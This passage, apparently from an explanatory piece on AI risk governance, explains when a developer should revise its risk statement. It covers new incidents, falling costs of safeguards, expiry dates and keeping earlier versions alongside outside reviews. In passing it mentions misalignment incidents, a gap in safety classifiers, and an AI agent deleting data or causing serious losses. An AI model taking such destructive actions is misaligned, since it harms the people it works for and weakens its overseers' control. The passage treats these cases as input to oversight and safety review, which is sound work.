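| A newly practicable measure | A past refusal may rest on an old price | Repeat the cost comparison |

Anthropic's August report gives real examples of three triggers. The company raised its misalignment rating because of the incidents, and the eleven-month gap in its classifiers led it to go back and raise its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in that rating because its best tests had become saturated.

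If the invented developer's estimate of 0.33 serious losses a year is right, there is about a 28% chance of at least one in any year, so a single loss would not prove the estimate wrong. The chance of two in a year is only about 4%, so after two losses the developer should presume the estimate is too low and restrict the agent while it investigates. It should also investigate near misses, such as a deletion that a reviewer stopped at the last moment, because they are more frequent than losses and reveal the same weaknesses.

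When a developer rejects a measure, it can work out in advance how far the cost must fall to trigger a review. Approving every new credential would prevent harm worth about £7.7 million a year on the upper-bound estimate. With a disproportion factor of 10, rejecting the measure is no longer clearly justified once its cost falls from £100 million to about £77 million. At £30 million, the developer would have to adopt it even on the central estimate. The cost could fall that far quickly if AI systems can soon do part of the approving reliably.

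Some changes happen gradually, as when customers give the agent more and more access, so the statement also needs an expiry date. A five-year limit suits a chemical plant but is far too long for a frontier model. Under the EU code, developers should update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic's second risk report came six months after its first.

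Whoever revises the statement should leave the old version online and mark what changed. In May, when Anthropic planned to correct the February report's section on automated research, METR published one review of the original text and another of the expected revision, and advised readers to rely on the first. Without the separate reviews, Anthropic's corrections would have made METR's criticisms look mistaken, and readers would have lost the record of what the company believed when it released the model.
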